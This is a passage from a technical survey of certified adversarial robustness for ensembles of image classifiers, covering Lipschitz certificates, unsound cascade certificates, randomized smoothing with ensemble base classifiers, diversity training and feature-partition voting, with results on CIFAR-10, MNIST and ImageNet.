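| β | Certified radius with G = 0.5 | Certified radius with G = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | Unlimited |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 100 | 0.068 | 0.071 |
| 10,000 | 0.0070 | 0.0071 |

When β is large, even perfect cancellation of the gradients barely increases the certified radius, because the gradient could be very different a short distance away. Ordinary networks have either a very large β or no finite β, since many contain units whose gradient jumps. Yang and colleagues conclude that applying the theorem to them directly would give a certified radius near zero. That result doesn't show that the networks are fragile, because the necessary condition also rules out almost nothing when β is large. Averaging a network's outputs over Gaussian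 noise with standard deviation σ limits β to 2/σ², so Yang and colleagues combine ensembles with this smoothing.

The theorem comparing ensembles with single models shows how much smoothness is needed. Suppose two members are both robust up to r, have equal margins and have gradients at right angles. If β is zero, their average is robust up to at least 1.41r. The guarantee shrinks as β grows relative to the margins. A number Δ measures the size of β relative to the margins, and the guaranteed radius is multiplied by (1−Δ)/(1+Δ). With Δ = 0.1 the radius is 1.16r, but with Δ = 0.2 it is 0.94r, so the theorem no longer guarantees an improvement. Even a guarantee above r may not exceed the radius of the more robust member, because r is only a radius that both members reach.

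### When robust members make a less robust ensemble

Petrov, Eiras and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying Ensembles*, replace the Lipschitz constant with the set S of all gradients a function can have, and call such a function S-Lipschitz. A Lipschitz constant gives only the length of the longest gradient, so the certified region has the same size in opposite directions. The set S also includes the gradients' directions. For a perturbation δ, the function can rise by at most the largest value of s·δ over all s in S. When the function is a rival class's score minus the predicted class's score, this bound certifies every δ for which the rise is smaller than the predicted class's lead.

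One of their examples has a single input value, x, and two classes. The first class's score has slope 0.1 up to x = 3 and 1.1 beyond it, while the second's has slopes 0.3 and 1.3 over the same ranges. At x = 2, the first class leads by 0.2. The largest slope is 1.3, so the usual Lipschitz certificate only covers changes of up to 0.2/2.6, or about 0.08. But the first class's lead always shrinks at a rate of 0.2 as x increases, so the prediction is safe for every decrease in x and for increases up to 1. A direct bound on the difference between the scores is tighter because it lets their shared movement cancel.

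Petrov and colleagues combine the gradient sets of an ensemble's members and compare the perturbations the ensemble certifies with those its members certify. If, within each member, all classes have the same gradient set, and all members rank the same classes first and second, the ensemble never certifies a perturbation that none of its members certifies. With two classes, the ensemble is also never actually robust to a perturbation unless at least one member is, because an average of margins can be positive only if at least one margin is positive.

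The ensemble's certified radius can still exceed every member's. Suppose two members have margins 1 − 2δ₁ and 1 − 2δ₂, where δ₁ and δ₂ are changes to two different input values. Each member has a radius of 0.5, but their average, 1 − δ₁ − δ₂, has a radius of 0.71. Each member is unaffected by the change that affects the other, so the gain that Yang and colleagues prove is consistent with the limit found by Petrov and colleagues.

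An ensemble can also gain when its members agree on the first choice but not the second. If one network gives cat, dog and truck probabilities of 0.6, 0.4 and 0, and another gives 0.6, 0 and 0.4, cat leads by 0.2 in each. In their average, cat leads by 0.4, which doubles the certified radius if both networks have the same Lipschitz constant. This supports the idea behind the training method of Pang and colleagues, but only for networks whose Lipschitz constants are controlled.

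For equally smooth members, the largest lead that any ensemble can reach is

a + (1−a)/2 − (1−a)/(2(C−1)),

where a is the largest lead among the members and C is the number of classes. With ten classes, averaging can raise a lead of 0.2 to at most 0.56, and a lead of 0.9 to at most 0.94. Members that are already robust therefore have little to gain. With two classes the gain is zero. Nine members with nine different second choices are enough to reach the limit for ten classes, so adding more cannot raise it.

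If members disagree about the most likely class, the ensemble can lose all of its certified robustness. For example, if one network gives "cat" a probability of 0.8 and "dog" 0.2, and another gives the reverse, each has a lead of 0.6, but their average is a tie. Petrov and colleagues found a similar case in which six networks trained on CIFAR-10 were split between "horse" and "deer" on one image. The smallest lead of any single network was 0.09, but the ensemble's was 0.007. The image would probably confuse people too, so Petrov and colleagues suggest that the small lead may be a sign of good calibration.

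They also measured average leads for four ensembles of networks that Horváth and colleagues had trained. They smoothed each network with Gaussian noise before averaging, which gave all members of an ensemble the same Lipschitz constant and made their certified radii proportional to their leads. The best and worst members in the table may differ from image to image.

| Ensemble | Best member | One fixed member | Ensemble | Worst member |
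|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six networks, CIFAR-10, σ = 0.25 | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.59 |
| Six networks, CIFAR-10, σ = 0.5 | 0.76 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| Six networks, CIFAR-10, σ = 1 | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.37 |
| Three networks, ImageNet, σ = 1 | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.44 |

None of the CIFAR-10 ensembles had a larger lead than its best member on any of 1,000 images, and the ImageNet ensemble had a larger lead on only 7 of 500. The ensembles had a smaller lead than their worst member on 3% to 4% of the CIFAR-10 images and 10% of the ImageNet images. Petrov and colleagues conclude that using one of the networks alone is better for robustness.

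That conclusion is about how stable a prediction is, whether or not it is correct. The table measures the lead of the first choice over the second, so a network that is confidently wrong counts as robust. When all members agree, the ensemble's lead is never smaller than their mean lead, so the lower averages in the table must come from images where they disagree. At least one member is wrong on each of those images, and losing a certificate for a wrong answer does not reduce certified accuracy. If every member is correct, the ensemble certifies at least the perturbations that all of them certify.

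### Certifying the ensemble as one network

Certificates built from the members' own guarantees can miss robustness, because those guarantees do not show whether one perturbation can fool several members at once. A verifier can check this if it treats the ensemble as a single network. *Verification-Aided Deep Ensemble Selection* places the members side by side behind a shared input layer and adds a final layer that averages their outputs, so standard verification software can process the combined network. Looking inside the members also gives tighter certificates against tampering with training labels, as *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) shows.

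Jonas and Evans certified averaging ensembles jointly on MNIST digits. Their main method encloses all the outputs the network can produce within the perturbation budget in a larger, simpler set, then checks that the correct class wins everywhere in that set. The certificate is sound, but the method may fail to certify a robust image. The table shows results at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1.

| Model | Certified test images | Errors on clean images |
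|---|---|---|
| One network, trained to be robust on all digits | 72.7% | 5.0% |
| Two networks, five digits each | 78.1% | 3.0% |
| Five networks, two digits each | 85.3% | 1.7% |
| Ten networks, one digit each | 85.6% | 1.5% |

The improvement depended on specialised training. Every member learned to recognise all ten digits, but each learned to resist perturbations only on its own digits. The member trained to be robust on images of a 3 was certified robust on 84.2% of those images but on only 8.5% of the whole test set. Making one digit robust is apparently easier than making all ten robust, and the averaged network kept most of what each member had learned.

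How Jonas and Evans divided the task also mattered. When they trained one network to resist changes into even digits and another to resist changes into odd ones, the pair certified only 35.6% of the images. They suggest this is because the test starts from each image and looks for any wrong answer, and neither network had learned to prevent all of them.

The members specialize in different digits, so the table does not show what happens when an ensemble gains more members of the same kind. Once every digit has its own specialist, an eleventh network has no new digit to cover. Going from five networks to ten added only 0.3 percentage points. Jonas and Evans also did not test a single network as large as the whole ensemble, and such a network might have certified as many images.

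Such specialised members had to be certified jointly. Jonas and Evans also tried to certify a majority vote of five networks by certifying each one separately, but could certify almost none of the images. Only one of the five networks had learned to be robust on any given digit, so the median of their certified radii was nearly always 0.

Certifying the members separately works better under unanimity, because one certified member is enough to prevent a wrong answer, though not a rejection. With ten specialists, unanimity certified 85.4% of the images against wrong answers, but rejected 9.7% of clean images.

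Joint verification becomes slow as networks grow. Jonas and Evans also tried an exact method, mixed-integer programming, on two small networks and their average. At every distance tested, it certified more of 100 test images for the average than for either network. But it did not always finish within the limit of 240 seconds per image, and it was too slow for the larger networks in the table.

### Why cascades give false certificates

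An ensemble of specialists could also try to choose the right member for each image. A cascade does this by running its members in a fixed order and using the first one that can certify its own answer at the chosen radius. If none can, it uses the last member's answer without a certificate. Mangal and colleagues prove that using the chosen member's certificate as the ensemble's is unsound, even if every member's certificates are correct.

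Suppose the input is a single number and the required radius is 1. The first member predicts "cat" below 0 and "dog" above it, while the second predicts "cat" below 2 and "dog" above it. At 0.8, the first member is too close to its boundary to certify "dog". The second is 1.2 from its own boundary, so the cascade returns "cat" with a certificate that no change smaller than 1 can alter the prediction. But increasing the input by only 0.4, to 1.2, puts the first member far enough from its boundary to certify "dog", so the cascade returns "dog" instead.

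Both members' certificates are correct. The second member outputs "cat" for every input within 1 of 0.8, but its certificate does not guarantee that the cascade will keep using that member. A sound certificate for the cascade would also have to show that it does not switch to an earlier member with a different answer at any nearby input.

Mangal and colleagues built an attack that exploits this weakness. It searches for a nearby input where one member certifies a different answer and all earlier members fail to certify theirs. It also searches for inputs where every earlier member fails to certify its answer and the last member is wrong. They tested the attack on published cascades by Eric Wong and colleagues. The table shows four of the 15 settings.

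| Images and budget | Best single network, certified | Cascade, claimed | Cascade, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ℓ∞ 0.1 | 95.5% | 96.3% | 11.2% |
| MNIST, ℓ2 1.58 | 43.5% | 75.6% | 43.5% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 2/255 | 52.7% | 64.9% | 58.2% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 36/255 | 50.3% | 58.7% | 57.2% |

The attack found false certificates in every setting. Mangal and colleagues write that the cascade's accuracy under attack was almost always lower than the certified accuracy of the best single network, but their results show this in only seven of the 15 settings, all seven on MNIST. On CIFAR-10 the cascades may be more robust than a single network, but accuracy under attack gives only an upper estimate of robustness, and the cascades' certificates cannot confirm it because some are false.

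Replacing the cascade with a vote makes the certificates sound but does not make these particular ensembles useful. Wong and colleagues had trained each later network only on the images that earlier ones could not certify, so the networks had almost no certified images in common. In the first setting in the table, a vote with equal weights certified 0.01% of the images. Mangal and colleagues then chose the voting weights to maximise certified accuracy. In all nine settings with an ℓ∞ budget, one network received at least 94% of the weight, so it decided every vote alone.

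## Randomized smoothing with an ensemble inside

Ordinary networks rarely have certificates large enough to be useful, so an ensemble certificate based on them is unlikely to be useful either. Randomized smoothing avoids this problem by deriving its certificate from random noise that the defender adds to the input. It works with a single network, and an ensemble can replace that network.

### From noisy votes to a certified radius

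In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter start with any classifier, called the base classifier. The defender makes many copies of an image and adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every input value of each copy. The base classifier labels each copy, and the most frequent label is the answer. As the number of copies grows, this answer converges to the output of a fixed function of the image, called the smoothed classifier.

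Suppose the base classifier labels a noisy copy "cat" with probability p, and p is above one half. Then no perturbation with an ℓ2 length below

σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

can change the smoothed classifier's answer. With σ = 0.5, the certified radius is 0.13 if p is 60%, 0.64 if p is 90% and 1.16 if p is 99%.

The proof considers the worst possible base classifier. A perturbation of length t shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by t, and we know only that the base classifier labels a share p of the original cloud "cat". The perturbation does the most damage when the points with other labels lie as far as possible in the direction of the shift. The worst base classifier therefore has a flat boundary perpendicular to the perturbation, at a distance of σΦ⁻¹(p) from the image. After the shift, it still labels a share Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − t/σ) of the copies "cat", which stays above one half while t is below σΦ⁻¹(p).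 Any other base classifier with the same p keeps at least that share.

Ford and colleagues used the same formula for the distance from an image to a linear classifier's nearest error. Here the formula holds for every base classifier, but it guarantees only the smoothed classifier's answer. Cohen and colleagues also prove that p alone cannot justify a larger radius, because the worst base classifier with that p fails just beyond it.

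A majority vote over noisy copies of an input can be certified, even with a single network, because we know exactly how a perturbation changes the distribution of those copies. It shifts them by its own length, so the distributions before and after the shift overlap by a known amount. A majority vote among ensemble members is similar, but it has no certificate of its own, even with a million networks, because no general rule limits how much a perturbation changes each network's output.

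### The ceiling set by sampling

Nobody can compute p exactly for a large neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it. They use 100 noisy copies to guess the winning class and 100,000 new ones to count how often the network predicts that class. They then use the count to calculate a lower bound on p with 99.9% confidence. If the bound is above one half, they insert it into the formula, and otherwise the method abstains. For example, if the network labels 90,000 of the 100,000 copies "cat", the bound is 89.7%, and the certified radius at σ = 0.5 is 0.63 instead of the 0.64 that p = 90% would give.

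If all n copies agree, the lower bound on p is still below 1, at 0.001^(1/n). For 100,000 copies this is 99.993%, which limits the certified radius to about 3.8σ. The limit is 3.2σ with 10,000 copies and 4.3σ with a million. It depends only on the number of copies and the confidence level, so an ensemble cannot raise it, whatever its size.

More noise raises the largest radius that can be certified but makes the images harder to recognise. In the ImageNet experiments by Cohen and colleagues, σ = 0.25 worked best for a radius of 0.5, with a certified accuracy of 49% and an accuracy of 67% on clean images. For a radius of 3, σ = 1 worked best, but certified accuracy fell to 12% and clean accuracy to 44%. The base classifier also has to train on noisy images, because noise this strong makes them very different from clean ones.

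Certifying one ImageNet image took 110 seconds on a graphics processor. *RRISE* (2026) puts the time for all 50,000 validation images at more than 1,500 processor-hours. Ordinary predictions need far fewer copies, and with 100 copies a prediction took 0.15 seconds, although the method abstained on 12% of images. An attacker who stays within the certified radius cannot make the smoothed classifier wrong, but can push its vote close to a tie, so the method often abstains when it uses few copies.

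### What averaging adds

Horváth and colleagues use an ensemble as the base classifier. For each noisy copy, they average the raw class scores of K networks and take the class with the highest average. Each copy still gets one label, so the theorem applies unchanged. The ensemble can therefore enlarge the radius only by raising p.

A simplified version of their model shows by how much. Suppose there are two classes, every member has the same margin m on the clean image, and noise adds a Gaussian response with mean zero and standard deviation s. A member then labels a noisy copy correctly with probability Φ(m/s), which gives a certified radius of σm/s. Let ζ be the correlation between two members' responses to the same noise. By the shared-variance formula, averaging reduces the standard deviation to s√((1+(K−1)ζ)/K), so the radius grows by a factor of

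√(K/(1+(K−1)ζ)).

As K increases, the factor approaches 1/√ζ.

| Correlation ζ | K = 3 | K = 5 | K = 10 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.37 | 1.51 | 1.64 | 1.83 |
| 0.5 | 1.22 | 1.29 | 1.35 | 1.41 |
| 0.9 | 1.04 | 1.04 | 1.05 | 1.05 |

Smoothing does not change a linear classifier's predictions, and it certifies the true distance to the boundary, up to the sampling ceiling. In the earlier linear example, it would therefore certify the increase in distance from 0.32 with one member to nearly 1 with a large ensemble. The members' Lipschitz constants alone could not certify this increase.

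Averaging increases the radius only if it comes before the vote. Suppose each member labels 84% of the noisy copies correctly, which gives a radius of σ. If we smooth each member separately and then average their vote shares, the result is still 84%, however many members there are. If we instead average the scores of ten members on each copy, with ζ = 0.5, and then take the vote across copies, 91% of the copies are labeled correctly and the radius is 1.35σ.

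Liu, Feng and colleagues (2020) point out in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Smoothed Weighted Ensembling* that smoothing and averaging give the same result in either order when both operate on class probabilities. Turning each noisy copy's average into a single vote makes the order matter, and the gain in the formula comes from that step. Petrov and colleagues smoothed each network before averaging, which is probably one reason they found no benefit from networks that Horváth and colleagues had trained.

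Real members also differ on the clean image. As the ensemble grows, p approaches the share of noisy copies that the limit predictor labels correctly, so the certified radius levels off. If the limit predictor is wrong on most noisy copies of an image, a large ensemble has no certified radius for that image, even if some of its members have a small one.

Adding ensemble members can raise p itself, whereas adding noisy copies only makes the estimate of p more precise. For one test image, Horváth and colleagues fitted their model to 50 small networks and calculated the expected radius with 1,000 noisy copies. Going from one network to 50 increased the radius by 191%, while using 50 times as many copies with one network increased it by only 28%. When p is already close to 1, however, the number of copies is the main limit on the radius, so extra copies help more than extra members.

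### Ten networks instead of one

Researchers often summarise robustness with the average certified radius, which counts an image as 0 if the prediction is wrong or the method abstains. Horváth and colleagues measured it on 500 CIFAR-10 images with 110-layer networks, σ = 0.5 and 100,000 noisy copies per image. The table also shows certified accuracy at two radii. Adversarial training here uses adversarial examples made for the smoothed classifier.

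| Training | Members | Average certified radius | Certified at 0.5 | Certified at 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy images | 1 | 0.535 | 42.2% | 10.8% |
| Noisy images | 10 | 0.648 | 49.8% | 15.0% |
| Consistency | 1 | 0.708 | 48.8% | 22.4% |
| Consistency | 10 | 0.756 | 49.4% | 26.2% |
| Adversarial | 1 | 0.707 | 46.0% | 28.0% |
| Adversarial | 10 | 0.730 | 45.8% | 30.4% |

Using ten networks instead of one increased the average radius by 21% with plain noise training, 7% with consistency training and 3% with adversarial training. At σ = 1, the gain with adversarial training was only 1%, so the range of 5% to 21% in the paper's abstract overstates the gain for such networks. One network with consistency or adversarial training had a larger average radius than ten with plain noise training, so changing the training method helped more than adding nine networks.

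This is probably because better training already makes each network respond less to noise, and the remaining responses are more alike. If every image followed the formula above, a gain of 21% would imply a ζ of about 0.65, and a gain of 3% would imply a ζ of about 0.93. Even with unlimited members, the radius could then grow by at most 24% and 4%, respectively. These estimates are rough because the formula ignores differences between members on clean images.

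The gain levels off quickly in practice too. The next table shows the average certified radius for ensembles of smaller, 20-layer networks.

| Training and noise level | K = 1 | K = 3 | K = 5 | K = 10 | K = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy images, σ = 0.25 | 0.434 | 0.486 | 0.500 | 0.510 | 0.517 |
| Noisy images, σ = 1 | 0.538 | 0.579 | 0.590 | 0.592 | 0.597 |
| Consistency, σ = 0.25 | 0.528 | 0.544 | 0.547 | 0.547 | 0.551 |

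Ensembles of three networks gave 63% to 70% of the improvement from 50 networks, and ensembles of five gave 80% to 88%. With plain noise training at σ = 0.25, three small networks had a larger average radius than one 110-layer network (0.486 against 0.450), with about half as many parameters in total. But the deeper network was a weak baseline, because at σ = 0.5 it was no better than a single small one.

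Randomized smoothing is already slow, and an ensemble multiplies the time it takes. Certifying 500 images took about four hours with one 110-layer network and 41 hours with ten. Horváth and colleagues reduced this time in two ways, one of which applies when the user needs only a yes or no answer at a chosen radius. The method starts with 100 noisy copies of the image and, if the answer is still unclear, continues with 1,000, 10,000 and finally 120,000 new copies, stopping as soon as the answer is clear. Each stage uses a stricter confidence level so that the overall error probability stays at 0.1%.

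The other saving comes from running the members in a fixed order, starting with the most accurate. If the first five give the same prediction on a noisy copy, the method skips the remaining five. With both savings, certification was between 10 and 67 times faster in the six settings tested, so ten networks took no longer than a single one under the standard procedure. Stopping early also makes a single network faster, so an ensemble still needs more compute when both use it.

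The certificate remains valid when members are skipped, because the skipping rule is part of the base classifier and the theorem holds for every base classifier. Mangal and colleagues found false certificates in cascades, where a small perturbation could change which member answered, but here the noisy votes already include any such switching.

### Training members to respond differently

Yang and colleagues developed diversity-regularized training to lower the correlation between ensemble members instead of adding more of them. The method is based on their result that an averaging ensemble is more robust if its members have large margins and their gradients point in different directions.

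The method trains three networks together on noisy images. For each pair of networks that both classify an image correctly, it adds two penalties to the usual loss. Both penalties use each network's margin, which is the correct class's lead over that network's second choice. The first penalty is the length of the sum of the two margins' gradients. If both gradients have length 1, their sum has length 2 when they point the same way, 1.41 when they are at right angles and 0 when they are opposite. The second penalty is larger when the two margins are small.

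The table shows certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, with the ensembles averaging the outputs of three networks.

| Training | Model | Radius 0 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1 | Radius 1.5 | Radius 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy images | One network | 78.9% | 47.4% | 23.1% | 13.6% | 7.3% |
| Noisy images | Plain ensemble | 80.8% | 53.6% | 29.2% | 15.9% | 8.9% |
| Noisy images | Diversity-trained ensemble | 81.5% | 57.9% | 34.2% | 24.9% | 16.4% |
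| Adversarial | One network | 68.9% | 54.4% | 34.8% | 21.9% | 15.7% |
| Adversarial | Plain ensemble | 71.8% | 57.8% | 36.2% | 24.2% | 16.0% |
| Adversarial | Diversity-trained ensemble | 72.6% | 60.2% | 39.5% | 30.3% | 20.3% |

At a radius of 1.5, combining three adversarially trained networks raised certified accuracy by 2.3 percentage points, and diversity training added another 6.1. Diversity training also did better than methods by Pang and colleagues and others that reward diversity but were not designed for certification. When Yang and colleagues adapted two of these methods for smoothing, certified accuracy at large radii on MNIST and CIFAR-10 was 6 to 10 points lower than with diversity training.

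On ImageNet, diversity training lowered the ensembles' accuracy at small radii. With adversarially trained members, accuracy at radius 0 fell from 55.2% to 49.8%, while certified accuracy at radius 3 rose only from 22.0% to 23.2%.

In the radius formula, adding members moves an ensemble closer to the limit of 1/√ζ, and greater diversity (lower ζ) raises that limit. Three members with ζ = 0.3 gain slightly more than ten with ζ = 0.5. Diversity may not explain the whole improvement, though, because the gradient penalty also favors shorter gradients in each network, which would help even without more diversity.

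The two research groups measured similar gains in certified accuracy from plain ensembles, but Horváth and colleagues call the gains significant and Yang and colleagues call them marginal. With adversarially trained networks, certified accuracy at a radius of 1.5 rose by 2.4 points in one study and 2.3 in the other.

Part of the difference comes from how the two papers report gains. Horváth and colleagues use relative changes, so an increase from 6.6% to 9.6% at a radius of 1.75 is reported as a 45% improvement. They also used up to ten networks of this size instead of three, and their largest gains came from plain noise training, which leaves more variation for the ensemble to average out. Yang and colleagues compare plain ensembles with their own ensembles, which perform much better. They write that plain ensembles usually gain less than 2%, but their CIFAR-10 results include gains of about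 six percentage points at radii of 0.5 and 1.

Such comparisons depend heavily on the starting network. The single adversarially trained network of Horváth and colleagues certified 28.0% of the images at a radius of 1.5, compared with 21.9% for the one Yang and colleagues used. Ten of Horváth and colleagues' networks reached 30.4% without diversity training, practically the same as three diversity-trained ones. The two studies used different training settings, so this does not show that diversity training is unnecessary, but its benefit could be smaller for stronger starting networks.

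### Unequal weights

Liu, Feng and colleagues proposed SWEEN, which gives the members unequal weights, chosen to minimise a loss on the training data, so a poor member can receive a small weight. They prove that, with enough randomly drawn members, some choice of weights comes within any chosen distance ε of the best achievable robustness. Here, "best" means the best among all weighted mixtures of networks that the training procedure could produce, as long as no network receives too extreme a weight.

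The theorem requires a number of members proportional to 1/ε⁴, so halving the gap could take 16 times as many. With 100 members, certifying one image by the standard procedure would take about ten million network evaluations. SWEEN reduces the number of evaluations by evaluating the members with the largest weights first and stopping early when the answer seems clear.

Learned weights have not shown a clear advantage over equal ones. In Yang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 comparison with adversarially trained members, SWEEN certified 22.4% of the images at a radius of 1.5, while equal weights certified 24.2%. Horváth and colleagues also found equal weights slightly better. They object that SWEEN does not fully account for sampling error, so its results describe robustness over a test set but do not certify individual images with high confidence.

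*CEAR* (Sadig, Maleki and colleagues, 2026) combines five networks that differ more from one another. Each network learns from the softened class probabilities of a teacher network and, in the full version, also trains with a different amount of noise. One version of the ensemble gives more weight to members with higher certified accuracy. Another uses the geometric median of the members' probabilities, the point with the smallest total distance to all of them, which limits the effect of a few extreme outputs.

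*CEAR* certifies robustness by applying the theorem by Cohen and colleagues with an ensemble as the base classifier. The certificate is valid for the same reason as in the earlier ensembles, but it adds no new protection, so any improvement has to come from a higher p. The noise that the method adds inside the ensemble does not invalidate the certificate, because the theorem also covers random base classifiers.

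The comparison is less convincing than the certificate because Sadig and colleagues tested *CEAR* only against a single smoothed network and SWEEN. At σ = 1 and a radius of 1 on CIFAR-10, *CEAR* with weighted members certified 20% of the images, SWEEN 16% and the single network 11%. But Horváth and colleagues had already certified 22.0% with one network and 24.8% with ten, using the same type of 110-layer network and plain noise training. *CEAR* therefore improves on a weak baseline, and its results do not show that it is better than a plain ensemble of well-trained networks.

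One result in *CEAR* may also be an error. At σ = 0.5, one version has a certified accuracy of 5% on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 2 (4σ), where every other entry in the table is 0. Certifying 4σ takes at least 218,000 noisy copies at 99.9% confidence, or about 95,000 at 95%, and all of them must agree.

Sadig and colleagues also report lower attack success rates, but these are weak evidence of the ensemble's benefit. The attacks on the single network targeted it directly, while the attacks on the ensembles targeted one member at a time. *CEAR* is also designed to mask its gradients.

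### Removing the noise first

Much larger improvements have come from cleaning each noisy copy before a single classifier labels it. A diffusion model, an image generator trained to remove noise, can do this. The denoiser and the classifier together form the base classifier, so the certificate remains valid. An ensemble cancels only the part of the noise response that differs between members, whereas a denoiser can also reduce the part they share.

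The denoiser sometimes estimates the noise wrongly and produces an image unlike those the classifier learned from. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues, 2025) therefore searches for noise that leads to especially harmful mistakes and trains the classifier on the resulting images. On CIFAR-10, this gave a certified accuracy of 46.6% at a radius of 1, compared with 42.8% when training on randomly chosen noise and 39.5% for the best diversity-trained ensemble, which used the same type of 110-layer classifier.

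The gap is larger on ImageNet. The table shows the best result for each radius among the noise levels tested.

| Base classifier | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1 | Radius 2 | Radius 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network, noisy images (Cohen and colleagues) | 49% | 37% | 19% | 12% |
| Three networks, consistency training (Horváth and colleagues) | 57.0% | 44.6% | 28.6% | 20.2% |
| Three networks, adversarial and diversity training (Yang and colleagues) | 46.6% | 44.4% | 30.4% | 23.2% |
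| Denoiser and one classifier (Hedayatnia and colleagues) | 74% | 64% | 40% | 29% |

Hedayatnia and colleagues tested their system on only 100 ImageNet images, so each percentage point is one image. Their system was also much larger, with 552 million parameters in the denoiser and 87 million in the classifier, while three of the networks Horváth and colleagues used have about 77 million together. Part of the advantage may come from size and better pretraining, but the system still certified 19 percentage points more images at a radius of 1 than either ensemble.

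Ensembles and denoisers can work together. Using an older kind of denoiser, Horváth and colleagues increased the average certified radius by up to 17% over the best single denoiser-classifier pair. Whether an ensemble would help as much with a modern diffusion model depends on how similar the remaining errors are.

Another weakness of the standard method is that it uses the same noise level σ for every image. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) adds a second network that chooses σ for each image. This choice needs its own certified radius because a small perturbation could otherwise change σ and invalidate the certificate, much as in a cascade.

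### Small changes to every pixel

The certificate covers all perturbations up to a certain ℓ2 length, so it is better suited to attacks that change a few input values a lot than to attacks that change every value slightly. If an attacker can change each of the d input values by up to ε (an ℓ∞ budget of ε), the perturbation can have an ℓ2 length of up to ε√d. Gaussian smoothing must then certify a radius of at least ε√d to cover that budget.

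For CIFAR-10 and an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, the required radius is 1.74. The ten adversarially trained networks of Horváth and colleagues certified 25.0% of the images at a radius of 1.75, so at least that share is safe against this budget. The best model on the RobustBench list reaches 75.28% under AutoAttack, but that is an upper estimate for a different model.

A typical ImageNet input has 150,528 values (224 × 224 pixels with three colour values each), which raises the required radius to 12.2. With 100,000 noisy copies, σ would have to be at least 3.2, more than three times the full brightness range, and hardly anything in the image would be recognisable. The radius of 3 at which Hedayatnia and colleagues certified 29% corresponds to an ℓ∞ budget of just under 2/255.

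Higher resolution can compensate for some of this. Cohen and colleagues note that larger images remain recognisable under stronger noise, because neighbouring pixels contain similar information. If we enlarge an image fourfold in each direction, a classifier that averages each block of 4 × 4 pixels can tolerate four times the σ, which quadruples the certified radius. But ε√d also quadruples, so the certified ℓ∞ budget stays the same. A classifier that relies on fine detail would not tolerate the additional noise.

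Other noise distributions can certify ℓ∞ budgets directly, but Horváth and colleagues cite two studies showing that the radius smoothing can certify for ℓ∞ and other norms beyond ℓ2 shrinks quickly as the number of dimensions grows. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) states more generally that smoothing can still certify robustness only to small attacks, and that doing so lowers accuracy on normal inputs.

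An ensemble can do little about this restriction, because it multiplies the radius by at most 1/√ζ, regardless of dimension. Raising the budget from 2/255 to 8/255 on ImageNet would require a radius about four times as large, and therefore a ζ of about 0.06 or less. Even with such dissimilar members, the sampling ceiling would limit the radius to 3.8 for σ = 1, well short of the 12.2 needed.

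## Ensembles whose members each see part of the input

In nearly every ensemble described so far, each member receives the whole image, so an attacker who changes one pixel may change every vote. If each member instead receives its own part of the image, a changed pixel can affect only one vote, and the robustness guarantee depends directly on the number of members.

### Counting the votes

Suppose a designer divides the input's features into K non-overlapping blocks and trains one member on each block. Each member then votes on a new input using only its own block, and the class with the most votes wins. Because each feature belongs to only one block, altering it can change at most one vote.

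The most damaging change moves a vote from the winning class to the runner-up, which reduces the winner's lead by two. Moving a vote from a third class to the runner-up reduces it by only one. If the winner has n₁ votes and the runner-up n₂, the winner therefore stays ahead after r altered features if

2r < n₁ − n₂.

With 100 blocks and a vote of 70 to 20, an attacker can alter any 24 blocks and the winner still leads by at least 46 to 44, but altering a 25th could produce a tie. With 10 blocks and a vote of 7 to 2, the winner still leads by at least 5 to 4 after any 2 blocks are altered, but altering a third could reverse the result. Within those blocks, the attacker may change any number of features by any amount.

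If the vote shares stay at 70% and 20%, the number of altered features tolerated grows in proportion to the number of blocks, K, and reaches 249 with 1,000 blocks. The tolerated share of blocks stays at about a quarter, and even a unanimous vote tolerates no more than half. *Feature Partitioning for Robust Tree Ensembles and their Certification in Adversarial Scenarios* (2020) describes an early version of the design, which trains 2b+1 decision trees on separate blocks to withstand b corrupted features. The attacker can affect at most b trees, but the other b+1 trees outvote them only if all b+1 agree.

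The proof does not assume that members fail independently or respond smoothly, and the certificate involves no sampling error. The result is consistent with the earlier finding that an ensemble's gains level off as it adds members of the same kind, because going from 10 blocks to 100 replaces all ten members with new ones that each see a tenth as much of the input. Training ten networks with different seeds on each of the original 10 blocks would also give 100 votes, but one altered feature could change ten of them. A vote of 70 to 20 would then tolerate only 2 altered blocks, as before.

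### Smaller blocks, weaker members

In practice, the vote shares change as the blocks shrink, because each member has less information and cannot use relationships between features in different blocks. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2023), in *Provable Robustness Against a Union of ℓ0 Adversarial Attacks*, measured this effect for their version of the design, feature partition aggregation.

For CIFAR-10, each pixel, with its three colour values, counted as one feature, for a total of 1,024 features. Each member was a small network that received every K-th pixel, with the others set to zero. The table shows accuracy on clean images and certified accuracy for three different numbers of altered pixels. The last column gives the largest number of altered pixels for which the ensemble certified the correct answer on at least half of all test images.

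| Members K | Pixels per member | Clean accuracy | 13 altered pixels | 26 altered pixels | 52 altered pixels | Median tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 205 | 91.5% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2 |
| 25 | 41 | 78.7% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 8 |
| 55 | 19 | 70.4% | 44.1% | 10.1% | 0% | 10 |
| 115 | 9 | 62.4% | 47.7% | 33.5% | 7.0% | 11 |
| 250 | 4 | 53.3% | 44.0% | 35.6% | 21.5% | 4 |
| 500 | 2 | 43.8% | 38.8% | 33.6% | 24.7% | None |
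| 1,024 | 1 | 33.0% | 29.7% | 27.0% | 21.7% | None |

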